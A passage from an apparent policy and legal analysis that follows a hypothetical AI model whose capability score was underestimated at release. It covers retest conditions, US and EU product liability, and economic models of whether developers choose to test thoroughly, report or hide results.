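- an extra retest within four weeks if someone publishes a technique that substantially raises the scores of similar models;
- a return to the stricter class if M reaches 50%, the leaders' score on day 0, with duties starting when the developer reports the result;
- an end to the exemption if the developer misses a deadline.

The third condition would settle the starting date and the comparison in advance. Settling them in court could otherwise take years. Under the last condition, the developer would gain nothing by delaying.

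The table uses the earlier exposure units, where one unit is a day of misuse with no extra safeguards. It covers exposure up to day 513 and assumes, as in the staged schedule, that the developer adds limits a week after the result and better safeguards after 90 days.

| How the 55% comes to light | Result | Exposure with strong safeguards | Exposure with weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders find it and the regulator confirms it | Day 330 | 389 | 459 |
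| Scheduled retest, on time | Day 120 | 221 | 375 |
| Scheduled retest, 4.6 months late | Day 260 | 333 | 431 |
| Extra retest after a new technique on day 200 | Day 228 | 307 | 418 |

If a larger token budget was enough to reach 55%, an on-time retest would have cut exposure by 43% with strong safeguards and 18% with weak ones. A retest as late as the median overdue drug study would have finished only ten days before the outsiders published. The last row covers the case where reaching 55% depended on a technique that first appeared on day 200. The retest on day 120 would then have given 22% again, and only the extra retest would have detected the change.

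None of this would have helped much if the developer had published the weights on day 0. The Commission would also have needed to make it a condition that only the developer host M until M passed the first retest. Even that condition would not have protected anyone from a technique invented on day 200, because the weights could have been public for 80 days by then.

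## Who pays for harm when the finding was wrong

Suppose that on day 200, criminals use Model M to break into a hospital's computers. Surgeons have to postpone an operation, a patient suffers permanent injury, and the hospital spends €2 million restoring its systems. The outsiders will not publish their result for another 70 days, so everyone still believes the 22% figure. Nobody can find the criminals, and the patient and the hospital sue M's developer.

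The developer replies that it followed every rule for models below the threshold, and that the Commission had accepted M as one of them. Most courts treat this as relevant evidence, but it is seldom a complete defence.

### Compliance as evidence in American courts

Injury claims in the United States mostly fall under state law. Section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, gives the usual approach. A product that violates a safety rule is defective with respect to the risk the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the jury should consider that but can still find a defect. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the same treatment of negligence.

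The Restatement's commentary gives compliance more weight when the rule is recent, addresses the exact issue in dispute, and came out of a thorough expert process. It gives compliance little or no weight if someone gave the agency false information or withheld information it needed. M's acceptance is recent, but the Commission decided only whether M was among the most capable models, while the issue in the patient's case is whether M had adequate safeguards against hackers.

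Wittlin (2024), in *Evidence of Compliance*, distinguishes three uses of compliance as evidence. It might show that the company behaved reasonably, serve as a kind of expert opinion that the product is not too dangerous, or support a specific fact on which the agency relied. M's developer can use the acceptance to show that it behaved reasonably if it tested honestly. The acceptance is weak as expert opinion because the Commission gave no opinion on M's safeguards. The specific fact is the 22% score, which the outsiders' result has since undermined.

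A minority of states exclude such evidence from some cases. In Pennsylvania, a carpenter fell through the platform of a mobile scaffold, and the manufacturer wanted to tell the jury that the scaffold met government and industry standards. The state's Supreme Court ruled that such evidence could not be used in product liability cases, in an opinion by Justice Mundy (2023). A jury there might never hear about M's acceptance if the patient sued only over the product and not over the developer's conduct.

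The patient also has to persuade the court that M is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue over her son's suicide, and treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

### When official approval blocks a claim

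A company has a much stronger defence if federal law overrides, or "preempts", the state law behind the claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred a patient's claims over a balloon catheter that had burst in his artery. It did so because the federal law on medical devices forbids states to add their own safety requirements, and the FDA had approved the catheter's design in its full review. That review averaged 1,200 hours per device, and the maker then needed permission to change the design in ways that affected safety.

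The same clause had not protected Medtronic from a patient's claims over its pacemaker in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). The FDA had checked only whether the pacemaker was substantially equivalent to an older device, a type of review that took about 20 hours on average. The Court considered this a review of equivalence, not of safety, and let the claims go ahead.

Even a full review does not always block a claim. Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way that its FDA-approved label did not rule out. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld her award of about $6.7 million. The law on drugs has no clause like the one for devices, and the maker could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA. The maker would have escaped liability only by showing "clear evidence" that the agency would have rejected the change.

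The Court explained what such evidence must show in *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), in which more than 500 patients had sued over thigh-bone fractures that they blamed on the osteoporosis drug Fosamax. The company must have fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and the FDA must have told the company that it would not approve the warning.

None of these cases protects M's developer today, because a European Commission decision cannot override American state law and Congress has not created an equivalent status. If Congress did, and copied the clause from the device law, M's acceptance would be much more like the pacemaker's clearance than the catheter's approval. The regulator would have compared M with other models using the developer's own scores. It would not have barred changes to M's design, and the developer could have added safeguards at any time without permission. The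 developer could not use *Albrecht* either, because the regulator did not know about the 55% and never refused a safeguard.

A developer that classified its own model would have an even weaker defence. There may be no official decision if the model is below the compute threshold or was classified under the company's own safety framework. A court that treated the developer's own finding as a complete defence would be letting the developer decide its own liability.

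### Approvals obtained by deception

If the developer had hidden an internal run that reached 50%, the patient might sue over the deception itself. *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) would be an obstacle if the regulator were a US federal agency. Patients with bone screws in their spines alleged that a consultant had misled the FDA by describing the screws as meant for arms and legs. The Supreme Court barred the claims because the FDA has the power to punish fraud itself. It also feared that applicants would send the agency too many documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

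The patient could still sue the developer for carelessly releasing M, and offer the hidden run as evidence of what it knew.

Michigan's drug liability law shows why it matters who decides whether a company committed fraud. From 1996, the law gave makers of FDA-approved drugs almost complete immunity from injury claims, unless the company had intentionally withheld or misrepresented information and the FDA would otherwise have refused or withdrawn approval. One federal appeals court held that, after *Buckman*, patients could use this exception only if the FDA itself had found fraud. Another let patients prove the fraud in court. The Supreme Court split 4–4 on the issue in 2008, which left both rulings in place.

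In 2011, a Michigan court held that the immunity stopped even the state from recovering public money it had spent on Vioxx. By then, Merck had agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle patients' claims over the drug. Michigan repealed the immunity in 2023.

An AI law with the same exception would depend on the regulator having time to investigate old rebuttals, which is doubtful for an evaluation unit of 36 people. Lawmakers could avoid this by expressly letting courts decide whether a developer hid results.

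### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. It replaces a directive from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products released on the 9th under neither directive.

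Which rules apply depends on when M was released, not when the injury happened. If M came out on 1 September 2026, the 1985 rules would apply to an injury on day 200, in March 2027, and it was never clear how far those rules covered software. A substantial modification or update could bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Training that greatly raised M's abilities might count, but a minor bug fix should not. The rest of this section assumes that M came out in 2027.

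EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

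If a country has missed the deadline for putting the Directive into national law, a patient there cannot rely on it directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law to match the Directive as far as they can, and the patient may be able to claim compensation from the state.

The patient can claim for the injury, but the hospital cannot recover its €2 million under the Directive, which compensates only people and does not cover data used for professional purposes. The hospital would have to sue for negligence under national law, where it would normally have to prove fault.

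The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. Its recitals name providers of AI systems as manufacturers but exclude information, such as e-books and source code. If M's developer had only published the weights, it might argue that a file of numbers is information. The patient would reply that the file's only use is to run as software. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that publishes a model to attract customers for its paid services would find it hard to claim this exemption.

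A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. M's developer could argue that criminal use doesn't make a model defective, just as it doesn't make a kitchen knife defective. The patient's better argument is that the safeguards were defective, because the developer chose them for a model that scored 22%, but the model it sold could score 55%.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability for a defective product is not reduced when a third party also caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a hacker exploiting a weakness in the product. Using the product to attack someone else is different, and no court has decided whether the rule applies there.

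**The compliance defence.** The Directive's compliance defence covers only defects that the legal requirements themselves caused. Nothing in the AI Act stopped M's developer from adding safeguards, so the defence does not apply. The court can still consider the acceptance when it decides what safety people could expect.

Breaking a rule has a greater effect, because the court must presume a defect if the product fails mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. If the Commission backdated M's stricter status to day 0, the patient could argue that the developer was already breaching Article 55 on day 200. The developer would object that Article 55 regulates how companies manage risk and is not a product safety requirement, or that the developer had no Article 55 duty at the time. Both objections are reasonable, but the dispute over when M's stricter status began could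 matter more in this lawsuit than in the Commission's case.

### Getting the developer's test records

The patient has to present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The outsiders' result and a police report that the criminals used M would probably be enough to obtain the test transcripts, any unreported scores and the records of the criminals' accounts. The court can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the material.

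If the developer refuses, the court must presume that M was defective. It may also have to presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. Under the recitals, the patient need not explain the inner workings of an AI system to benefit from this second rule. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

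The patient has three years to sue from the day he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. For the injury on day 200, that period would probably start no earlier than day 270, when the outsiders published. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product's release.

### What a later result can prove

A score from day 270 is good evidence of what M could do on day 200 if the weights did not change in between. It does not show that the developer should have found the ability, or that the criminals found it. If the criminals used M in the ordinary way and got the kind of help a 22% score implied, the outsiders' technique is irrelevant.

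The account records would show what M did. If the criminals drew out the hidden ability, that would also hurt the developer's case, because a small group without access to its internal tools had done something its own testers had not. If the criminals ran a downloaded copy, the developer would have no records, and the patient might be unable to prove much.

Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff cannot prove negligence or a defect by pointing to safety measures the defendant took after the injury, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make their products safer. If M's developer limited risky functions on day 337, the patient could not present that as an admission. The rule usually doesn't exclude later tests. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of a stress test that the manufacturer had run after a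 crash.

The patient would also need an expert to show that the outside testers used reliable methods. The developer could challenge the sample size and the number of attempts, or argue that the test questions may have leaked. If the regulator confirmed the result on new tasks, that would answer many of these objections.

In the EU, a later withdrawal or restriction by the Commission can be evidence of a defect, but it does not create a presumption of one. Releasing a better product or an update later does not by itself make the earlier version defective.

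Causation is harder to prove, because the patient has to show that proper testing would have prevented the injury. If the developer had found the 55% before release, it would presumably have had full safeguards in place on day 200. Under the earlier assumptions, these would have blocked 80% of misuse if they were strong and 40% if they were weak. An American court applying the "more likely than not" standard would award full damages if the safeguards were strong and nothing if they were weak. The Directive's presumption might help the patient even if they were weak, depending on how courts interpret "likely".

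### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The developer's best defence under the Directive is the development-risk defence. The developer has to prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect. Showing that it tested carefully is not enough.

The standard comes from the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The Commission had complained that British law turned strict liability into liability for negligence by making it depend on what a producer of similar products might be expected to discover. The Court dismissed the complaint, but explained that the test includes the most advanced knowledge and does not depend on an industry's usual practice or on what the producer actually knew. But the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went on sale.

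This is a stricter test than negligence. A developer that capped its token budget at 2 million could not defend itself by showing that all its competitors did the same, because AISI had already published evidence that larger budgets raise scores. A technique that a rival lab kept secret would not count against the developer, since nobody else had access to it.

The new Directive extends the test beyond the release date for products still under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, which M's developer can do every day if it hosts M. Suppose the outsiders relied on a technique first published on day 200. The table shows how the date of the injury would affect the defence.

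| Date of injury | What was known | If the developer hosts M | If it gave up control on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 150 | Nobody had published the technique | Defence available | Defence available |
| Day 200 | The technique had just come out | Defence probably available | Defence available |
| Day 250 | The technique had been public for 50 days, but nobody had reported trying it on M | Defence probably fails | Defence available |
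| Day 300 | The outsiders had published M's 55% | Defence fails | Defence available |

The developer might argue that it may choose the earlier date, because the Directive refers to knowledge at release "or" during the period of control. The recitals do not settle this. The recital that explains the defence mentions only the period of control, which supports the patient, but the one on national exceptions repeats both alternatives. It is also unclear when a developer that publishes weights gives up control, since it can release an improved version but cannot make anyone install it.

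The English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) suggests another limit. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when doctors knew that some blood carried the infection but could not tell which bags did. The High Court rejected the defence because the risk itself was known. By the same reasoning, M's patient could argue that developers have known since at least 2023 that finished models can have undiscovered abilities. The developer would answer that this general knowledge did not reveal what M could do. That answer seems sound for a truly new technique, but a court elsewhere in Europe might follow the English reasoning.

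Whether the defence is available also depends on the country, because the Directive lets governments exclude it in some circumstances. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products, according to Reed Smith. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that these differences may encourage claimants to look for the most favourable court.

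In the United States, a patient usually has to prove that the risk was foreseeable when the product went on sale. In 1982, New Jersey's highest court held asbestos companies liable even for dangers that nobody could have known about, but it largely retreated from that view in a drug case two years later.

### Warning people after day 270

A manufacturer's duties do not end when it sells a product. Section 10 of the Restatement requires a warning after sale if a reasonable seller would give one, and lists four conditions:

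- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- it can identify the people to warn, who probably don't know of the risk;
- it can reach them, and they can act on the warning;
- the risk is serious enough to justify the burden.

On day 270, M's developer has only an outside claim, but it cannot safely wait until the regulator confirms the result on day 330. Its own retest might cost about $14,000 and take a few weeks, so if someone were injured on day 320, a jury would probably ask why the developer had not finished one by then.

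Warnings work poorly for this kind of danger. Telling M's users that it is good at hacking would also tell criminals, and hospitals could do little in response to a general notice except check their defences. It makes more sense to warn businesses that run M in their own products, since they can limit what their customers do with it.

Adding safeguards would help more, but the Restatement generally doesn't require companies to recall products unless the government orders it. That limit suits a manufacturer that has already sold its goods. But a developer that hosts M still supplies it every day, so the patient injured on day 320 could claim that the developer knowingly supplied a dangerous service. If the developer had ignored the result, some American courts could also award punitive damages.

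In the EU, the developer might argue that M became defective only when the outsiders published their method. The Directive normally excuses a manufacturer if the defect arose after release, but not if the cause was a lack of safety updates within its control. Although the Directive doesn't require manufacturers to provide updates, it makes them liable for the harm if they don't.

### Whether compliance should be a full defence

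Supporters of a full defence argue that an expert agency can weigh a product's benefits and risks for everyone, while a jury sees one injured person. They say a developer that has satisfied the agency should be able to plan around its decision, without fifty states setting different standards afterwards. Hindsight bias strengthens the case, since jurors would know about both M's 55% and the patient's injury.

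These arguments assume that the agency examined the right danger and had reliable information. The Commission would have examined M's rank among models, using scores M's developer had chosen to report. A full defence would also leave the patient with the loss, even though the developer earned money from M and could have insured against such claims.

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in 1984. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks of their products, as M's developer does. Regulation works better when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. If M helped to cause €10 billion of damage, a developer with a turnover of €3 billion could not compensate everyone. Together, these considerations favour using both systems. The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) also raises the possibility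 of redesigning injury law to complement regulation.

Under Texas's compromise for ordinary products, a manufacturer that met mandatory federal safety standards is presumed not liable. The injured person can overcome this presumption by showing that the standards were inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information. Applied to M, such a rule would protect an honest developer if the regulator's test had been thorough. It would give little protection if the regulator had set no elicitation standard, and the Commission has set none for rebuttals.

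### Bills and debates

American legislators have proposed both more and less liability. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced the same year, would give developers conditional immunity from claims over errors by AI tools that professionals such as doctors use. Developers would have to publish technical documentation and update it within 30 days of discovering a new failure, so a developer that ignored a result contradicting its earlier finding would lose its immunity. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI acted autonomously.

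The European Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive in 2025. The directive would have made negligence easier to prove in cases involving AI, which could have helped the hospital. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act is enough. One Green member wants the rules to also cover testing and development.

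OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. Liability would then depend on a capability threshold. If liability depended on what a model can actually do, M's developer could be liable on day 200 even though its rebuttal was accepted. If it depended on the model's official class, the patient would have no claim under the framework, because M did not enter the stricter class until day 344.

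## How these rules affect whether developers test thoroughly

A developer must decide how thoroughly to test a model without knowing what the tests will show. A better test of Model M might have led to safeguards that stopped the attack on the hospital, but it would also have triggered expensive duties that the developer might otherwise never have faced. Fines, leniency, safe harbours and lawsuits all affect that choice, and some combinations give the developer a reason not to test thoroughly.

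### When it pays to know

Suppose a developer cares only about money. Its model, like M after day 0, is in the lighter class unless somebody shows that it belongs in the stricter one.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the model is above the threshold | 0.2 |
| K | Cost of thorough testing | €2 million |
| C | Cost of complying with the stricter duties | €30 million |
| d | Chance that outsiders find out if the developer does not | 0.4 |
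| F | Fine if they do | To be worked out |
| λ | Share of F that the developer pays if it reports itself | 0 at first |

The values are invented. K is far above the $14,000 computing cost in earlier examples because it also covers staff, outside evaluators and several elicitation methods. For now, the test is always right and the developer has to report the result.

A developer that doesn't test pays only if its model is above the threshold and outsiders discover this. The chance of both is qd, or 8%. It then has to comply and pay the fine, so ignorance costs on average:

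qd(C + F)

A developer that tests always pays K. If the model is above the threshold, it also pays for compliance and any reduced fine:

K + q(C + λF)

Testing is cheaper when the second amount is smaller than the first. Dividing both by q and moving the fines to one side gives the condition:

F(d − λ) > K/q + (1 − d)C

On the right side, K/q is €10 million, because a developer would have to test five models on average to find one above the threshold. The other term, €18 million, is the compliance cost that an ignorant developer avoids in the 60% of cases where outsiders find nothing. The total is €28 million.

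If a developer that reports itself pays no fine, F has to exceed 28/0.4, or €70 million. This would normally apply to a test before release, when the developer hasn't broken any rule yet. If the developer has to pay 20% of the fine, as it might after a late retest, F has to exceed €140 million. At 40% or more, no fine is large enough, because raising F then adds at least as much to the cost of discovering that the model is above the threshold as to the cost of being caught.

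M's developer could be fined at most €90 million. With a fine that large, not testing would cost it an average of €9.6 million, compared with €8 million for testing, so testing would be slightly cheaper. With the €13 million fine used in the leniency example, not testing would cost only €3.4 million. The Commission also has to prove negligence. If it could do so in fewer than 78% of the cases that outsiders expose, even the maximum fine would be too small to make testing cheaper.

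Smaller companies risk less, because the cap reaches €70 million only at a turnover of about €2.3 billion. On the Commission's reading, a developer below the compute threshold has no duty to test, so F is zero. Not testing costs such a developer €2.4 million, compared with €8 million for testing.

### How other rules change the fine that is needed

Each row below changes one thing in the basic case.

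| Change | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| None | €70 million |
| Testing costs nothing | €45 million |
| Testing delays the release by four weeks | €157.5 million |
| A developer that reports repays a €7 million gain | €87.5 million |
| Outsiders find the error only 20% of the time | €170 million |
| The developer thinks its model has only a 5% chance of being above the threshold | €145 million |
| The leading models overtake this one before anyone reclassifies it | €100 million |

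A developer may not want to run even a free test, because most of what it stands to lose is the cost of compliance. Among the costs of testing itself, delay matters much more than computing. A four-week delay costs M's developer €7 million whether or not the test finds anything. A regulator could therefore do more good by letting tests run alongside other release preparations than by subsidising them.

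The row on repaying a gain uses the leniency terms proposed earlier. The fine needed is just inside M's cap, but the example given with those terms set the fine for silence at only €20 million. A fine of that size could persuade a developer that already had the 55% result to report it, while leaving a developer that had not yet run the test better off not running it.

In the last row, M has fallen too far behind the leaders to enter the stricter class. An ignorant developer would then never pay the €30 million, even if outsiders caught it, so the fine would have to make up that amount. Comparing M with the leaders of day 0 removes this reward for late discovery.

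### Leniency and the developer that does not know

Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) found that leniency for people who report themselves has two advantages. The authorities don't have to spend money catching them, and those who report face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. The reduced fine only has to be slightly lower than what the offender would expect to pay by keeping quiet.

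A discount large enough to make developers report violations they already know about can be much too small to make them look for violations. M's developer doesn't know whether it has one to report until it tests. If the law set the reduced fine just below the expected one, at 39% of the full fine F, then F would have to exceed €2.8 billion before testing was worth its cost.

Pfaff and Sanchirico model companies that, like M's developer, have to investigate to learn whether they are complying with the law. One of their examples is the brewer Coors, which reviewed its Colorado operations and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never otherwise have known about.

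Under the effort-based fines they recommend, the expected fine is the same whether or not a company investigated. A regulator usually can't observe effort directly, but it can see how it caught the company. In their example, investigating raises the chance of being caught from 15% to 30%. The regulator finds a revealing document in 70% of its cases against companies that investigated and 20% of its cases against the others. It charges eight times the harm if there is no such document, and one and a third times if there is. (The article prints "one-third", but only one and a third makes the sums work.)

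A company that investigated would then expect to pay 0.21 × 1⅓ + 0.09 × 8 = 1 times the harm in fines. A company that didn't investigate would expect to pay the same amount, because 0.03 × 1⅓ + 0.12 × 8 also equals 1. Investigating therefore no longer raises a company's expected fines.

Applied to M, this would mean a smaller fine when the Commission's case rested on the developer's own detailed test logs and a larger one when there were none. This goes against the usual instinct to punish a company more when evidence shows it knew about a problem. The two approaches are compatible if developers that hid what their logs showed don't get the smaller fine.

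Pfaff and Sanchirico also propose an extra fine for problems that a company would have fixed if it had known about them, which they call "inverse negligence". M's developer would pay this fine if a test would have led the developer to add safeguards. The Commission would need a rough estimate of what those safeguards cost, since the extra fine should not apply to problems that were too expensive to fix.

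### Hiding a bad result

The example so far assumes that the developer must report whatever it finds. Suppose instead that it can test privately and hide a bad score, with a 50% chance that someone exposes it. This is higher than the 40% chance for an untested model because employees know about the result and records exist.

If there is no fine for reporting, a developer that reports pays €30 million for compliance. Hiding costs half of that amount plus half of the penalty for concealment, so reporting is cheaper only if the penalty exceeds €30 million. If a developer that reports must also repay a €7 million gain, the penalty has to exceed €44 million.

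A heavy penalty for hiding bad results makes reporting more honest, but it does not encourage testing. A lighter penalty can lead to more testing. If hiding a bad result cost a developer only €10 million, it could test and hide for €6 million on average, compared with €8 million for testing and reporting. It would then start testing once the fine for an undiscovered error passed €45 million instead of €70 million, but it would hide any bad results.

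*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies this trade-off for ordinary products. In their model, a company can pay to learn how much harm its product causes. Bad results lower its sales if it must disclose them, but if disclosure is voluntary, it publishes only good results. Buyers are only partly suspicious of silence, because a silent company may not have tested.

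Information is worth more to a company that can withhold it, so more companies test when disclosure is voluntary. Mandatory disclosure results in less information, but buyers can make better use of it. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society.

A duty to disclose test results can discourage testing even when testing is free. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) models this case. Without the duty, buyers assume that a silent seller is hiding something, which pushes the seller to test and publish the results. With the duty, buyers can believe that a silent seller hasn't tested, so the seller can skip testing without raising that suspicion.

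These results apply only partly to M. A good test result brings customers to the seller of an ordinary product, but after M's acceptance a second low score would gain its developer nothing, because M was already in the lighter class. The right to stay silent is therefore worth less. More importantly, the stricter duties protect people who never bought M and can't infer anything from its developer's silence. The case for mandatory disclosure is therefore stronger here than for ordinary products, provided that something else makes developers test.

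A similar choice comes up when developers let outside assessors work inside their companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that contracts for this work could let a company withdraw before the findings are published. More companies would agree to an assessment on those terms, but the assessments most worth reading would be the most likely to go unpublished. One compromise would let the company block publication but not a confidential report to the AI Office.

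### Imperfect tests and safe harbours

Real tests are imperfect, so suppose thorough testing detects 80% of models that are above the threshold. If the developer pays the full fine for an honest miss, F has to exceed about €76 million for testing to be worth its cost. A safe harbour that excuses honest misses lowers this to €61 million, because testing then also protects the developer from the fine if the test misses.

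Article 101 already works a little like this safe harbour, since it exempts developers that were not negligent from fines. The difficulty is deciding which tests qualify. Suppose a quick test costs €0.1 million and detects only 10% of models above the threshold. The table shows each option's average cost to the developer if the fine is €90 million, and the share of above-threshold models that someone eventually finds.

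| Choice | Average cost | Found by the developer | Found by anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | €9.6 million | 0% | 40% |
| Quick test, no protection | €9.3 million | 10% | 46% |
| Thorough test, no protection | €8.7 million | 80% | 88% |
| Thorough test, protected | €7.3 million | 80% | 88% |
| Quick test, protected | €2.9 million | 10% | 46% |

If a quick test and a thorough test earn the same protection from fines, the developer chooses the quick one. A larger fine won't change that choice, because the developer will never have to pay it. A safe harbour with a low standard is then worse than none, because without it this developer would have run the thorough test.

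Placing the burden of proof on the developer doesn't ensure thorough testing either. M's developer had to produce evidence before the Commission would let it leave the stricter class. Running no test would have cost it the full €30 million, so it was certain to run some test. But with neither test protecting it from a fine, it would have preferred the thorough one only if it expected a fine above about €79 million.

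*Test Design* reaches a related result for certification in general. When sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests tend to dominate the market, and a public authority can improve outcomes by raising the standard for a pass. For M, that means requiring a minimum standard of elicitation before any protection applies.

AI researchers and insurers disagree about how much protection to offer. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours because companies may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for AI insurance, warns against blanket immunity in return for certification. The two positions are compatible if protection depends on the quality of the test. Evidence from environmental audits in American states also supports limiting protection.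 Guerrero and Innes found that limited protections tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity raised it.

### Chosen ignorance

The chemical industry shows that companies may do little testing when outsiders rarely discover problems. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals on the market. She blamed this partly on American injury law, which requires victims to prove that the product caused their illness. That proof takes scientific studies that the manufacturer is best placed to run. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by not running these studies, whose results could be used as evidence against it.

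In the model's terms, d is close to zero. If outsiders had only a 5% chance of discovering M's true ability, the fine would have to exceed €770 million.

Wagner separates what a company could have found out from questions that science can't yet answer. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would need about 6 million rodents, half of them as controls. Nobody should blame a manufacturer for not running that study. M's developer, by contrast, could easily have tested M with a larger token budget. Failing to use a technique that nobody had invented by day 0 is as excusable as not running the rodent study.

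AI developers have less room than chemical companies to remain ignorant by choice, because an outsider with ordinary access can test a model in weeks, without waiting decades for people to fall ill. But developers still have far better access than outsiders, and they face some of the same legal incentives as chemical companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says companies are commonly advised by lawyers not to put dangers in writing, and argues that developers will tend to suppress such records unless the law requires them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that a company that publicly acknowledges catastrophic risks strengthens a later negligence claim against it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress the findings of investigations for this reason.

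Pressure to launch also discourages thorough testing. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) identifies an "incentive gradient" towards faster and simpler checks, caused by the race to deploy, competition between countries and the convenience of easy-to-run tests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that once a model is on sale, profit gives companies little reason to study its harms rigorously, which a retest of M would involve.

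Most of this is reasoning about companies' incentives. The published evidence is consistent with it but doesn't prove it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies scored only 32% for disclosing risks, lower than for disclosing capabilities. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks and under-report limitations. Neither finding shows whether a developer tested and didn't disclose the results, or never tested at all.

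The law could treat a developer's decision not to run an inexpensive test as proof of intent. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes a formal test under which a company is wilfully blind if it deliberately declined to run a low-cost check that would almost certainly have settled the question. A larger test of M would have been inexpensive, but it is easier to tell in hindsight whether it would have settled the question. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, wants liability law to make companies investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning, as well as disclose what they know.

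### What the calculation leaves out

**Reputation** can lower or raise the fine needed. If customers punish only companies that outsiders catch, and this costs M's developer €20 million, the fine needed falls from €70 million to €50 million. If customers punish self-reporting companies just as severely, it rises to €100 million. The second possibility is realistic. *Unmitigated?* (2026), on how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, finds that companies that disclose gain little credit and may even invite criticism. Either effect may matter little to very large companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) suggests that a single incident may be too small relative to Alphabet's revenue to warrant disclosure.

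A **harm** rule gives the developer a reason to test if it has to pay for injuries. If knowing about the 55% would let it add safeguards that save €10 million in expected damages whenever the model is above the threshold, the fine needed to make it test falls to €45 million. If they saved €28 million, it would test without any fine. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, found that strict liability can give companies the right incentive to learn about risks. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that, in his model, investigating doesn't raise the chance of being sued. It probably would for M, because injured people could demand the test records. Liability also does little to deter harm too large for the developer to pay for.

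Pride in the work is missing too. Engineers often want to know what they have built, and a strong programming score helps sell the product. OpenAI itself rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity, which a company that cared only about avoiding duties would not have done. These motives are probably weakest for the abilities regulators care about most, such as help with biological weapons, because few paying customers want them.

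**Rivals** affect this calculation only through the cost of delay. If they skip their tests and launch first, M's developer may lose customers permanently, and a four-week delay could cost much more than €7 million. A rule that makes every developer test at the same stage reduces that loss.

Businesses that build products on M are also missing. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and a company that adapts its technology for one field. It finds that weak safety requirements for the second company alone can make the final product less safe, because the developer can cut its own safety effort and leave the other company to meet the standard. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models competition and bargaining between the companies more fully, does not find this effect. The disagreement is a reason to be careful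 about moving the testing duty from M's developer to its customers.

### Mandatory tests

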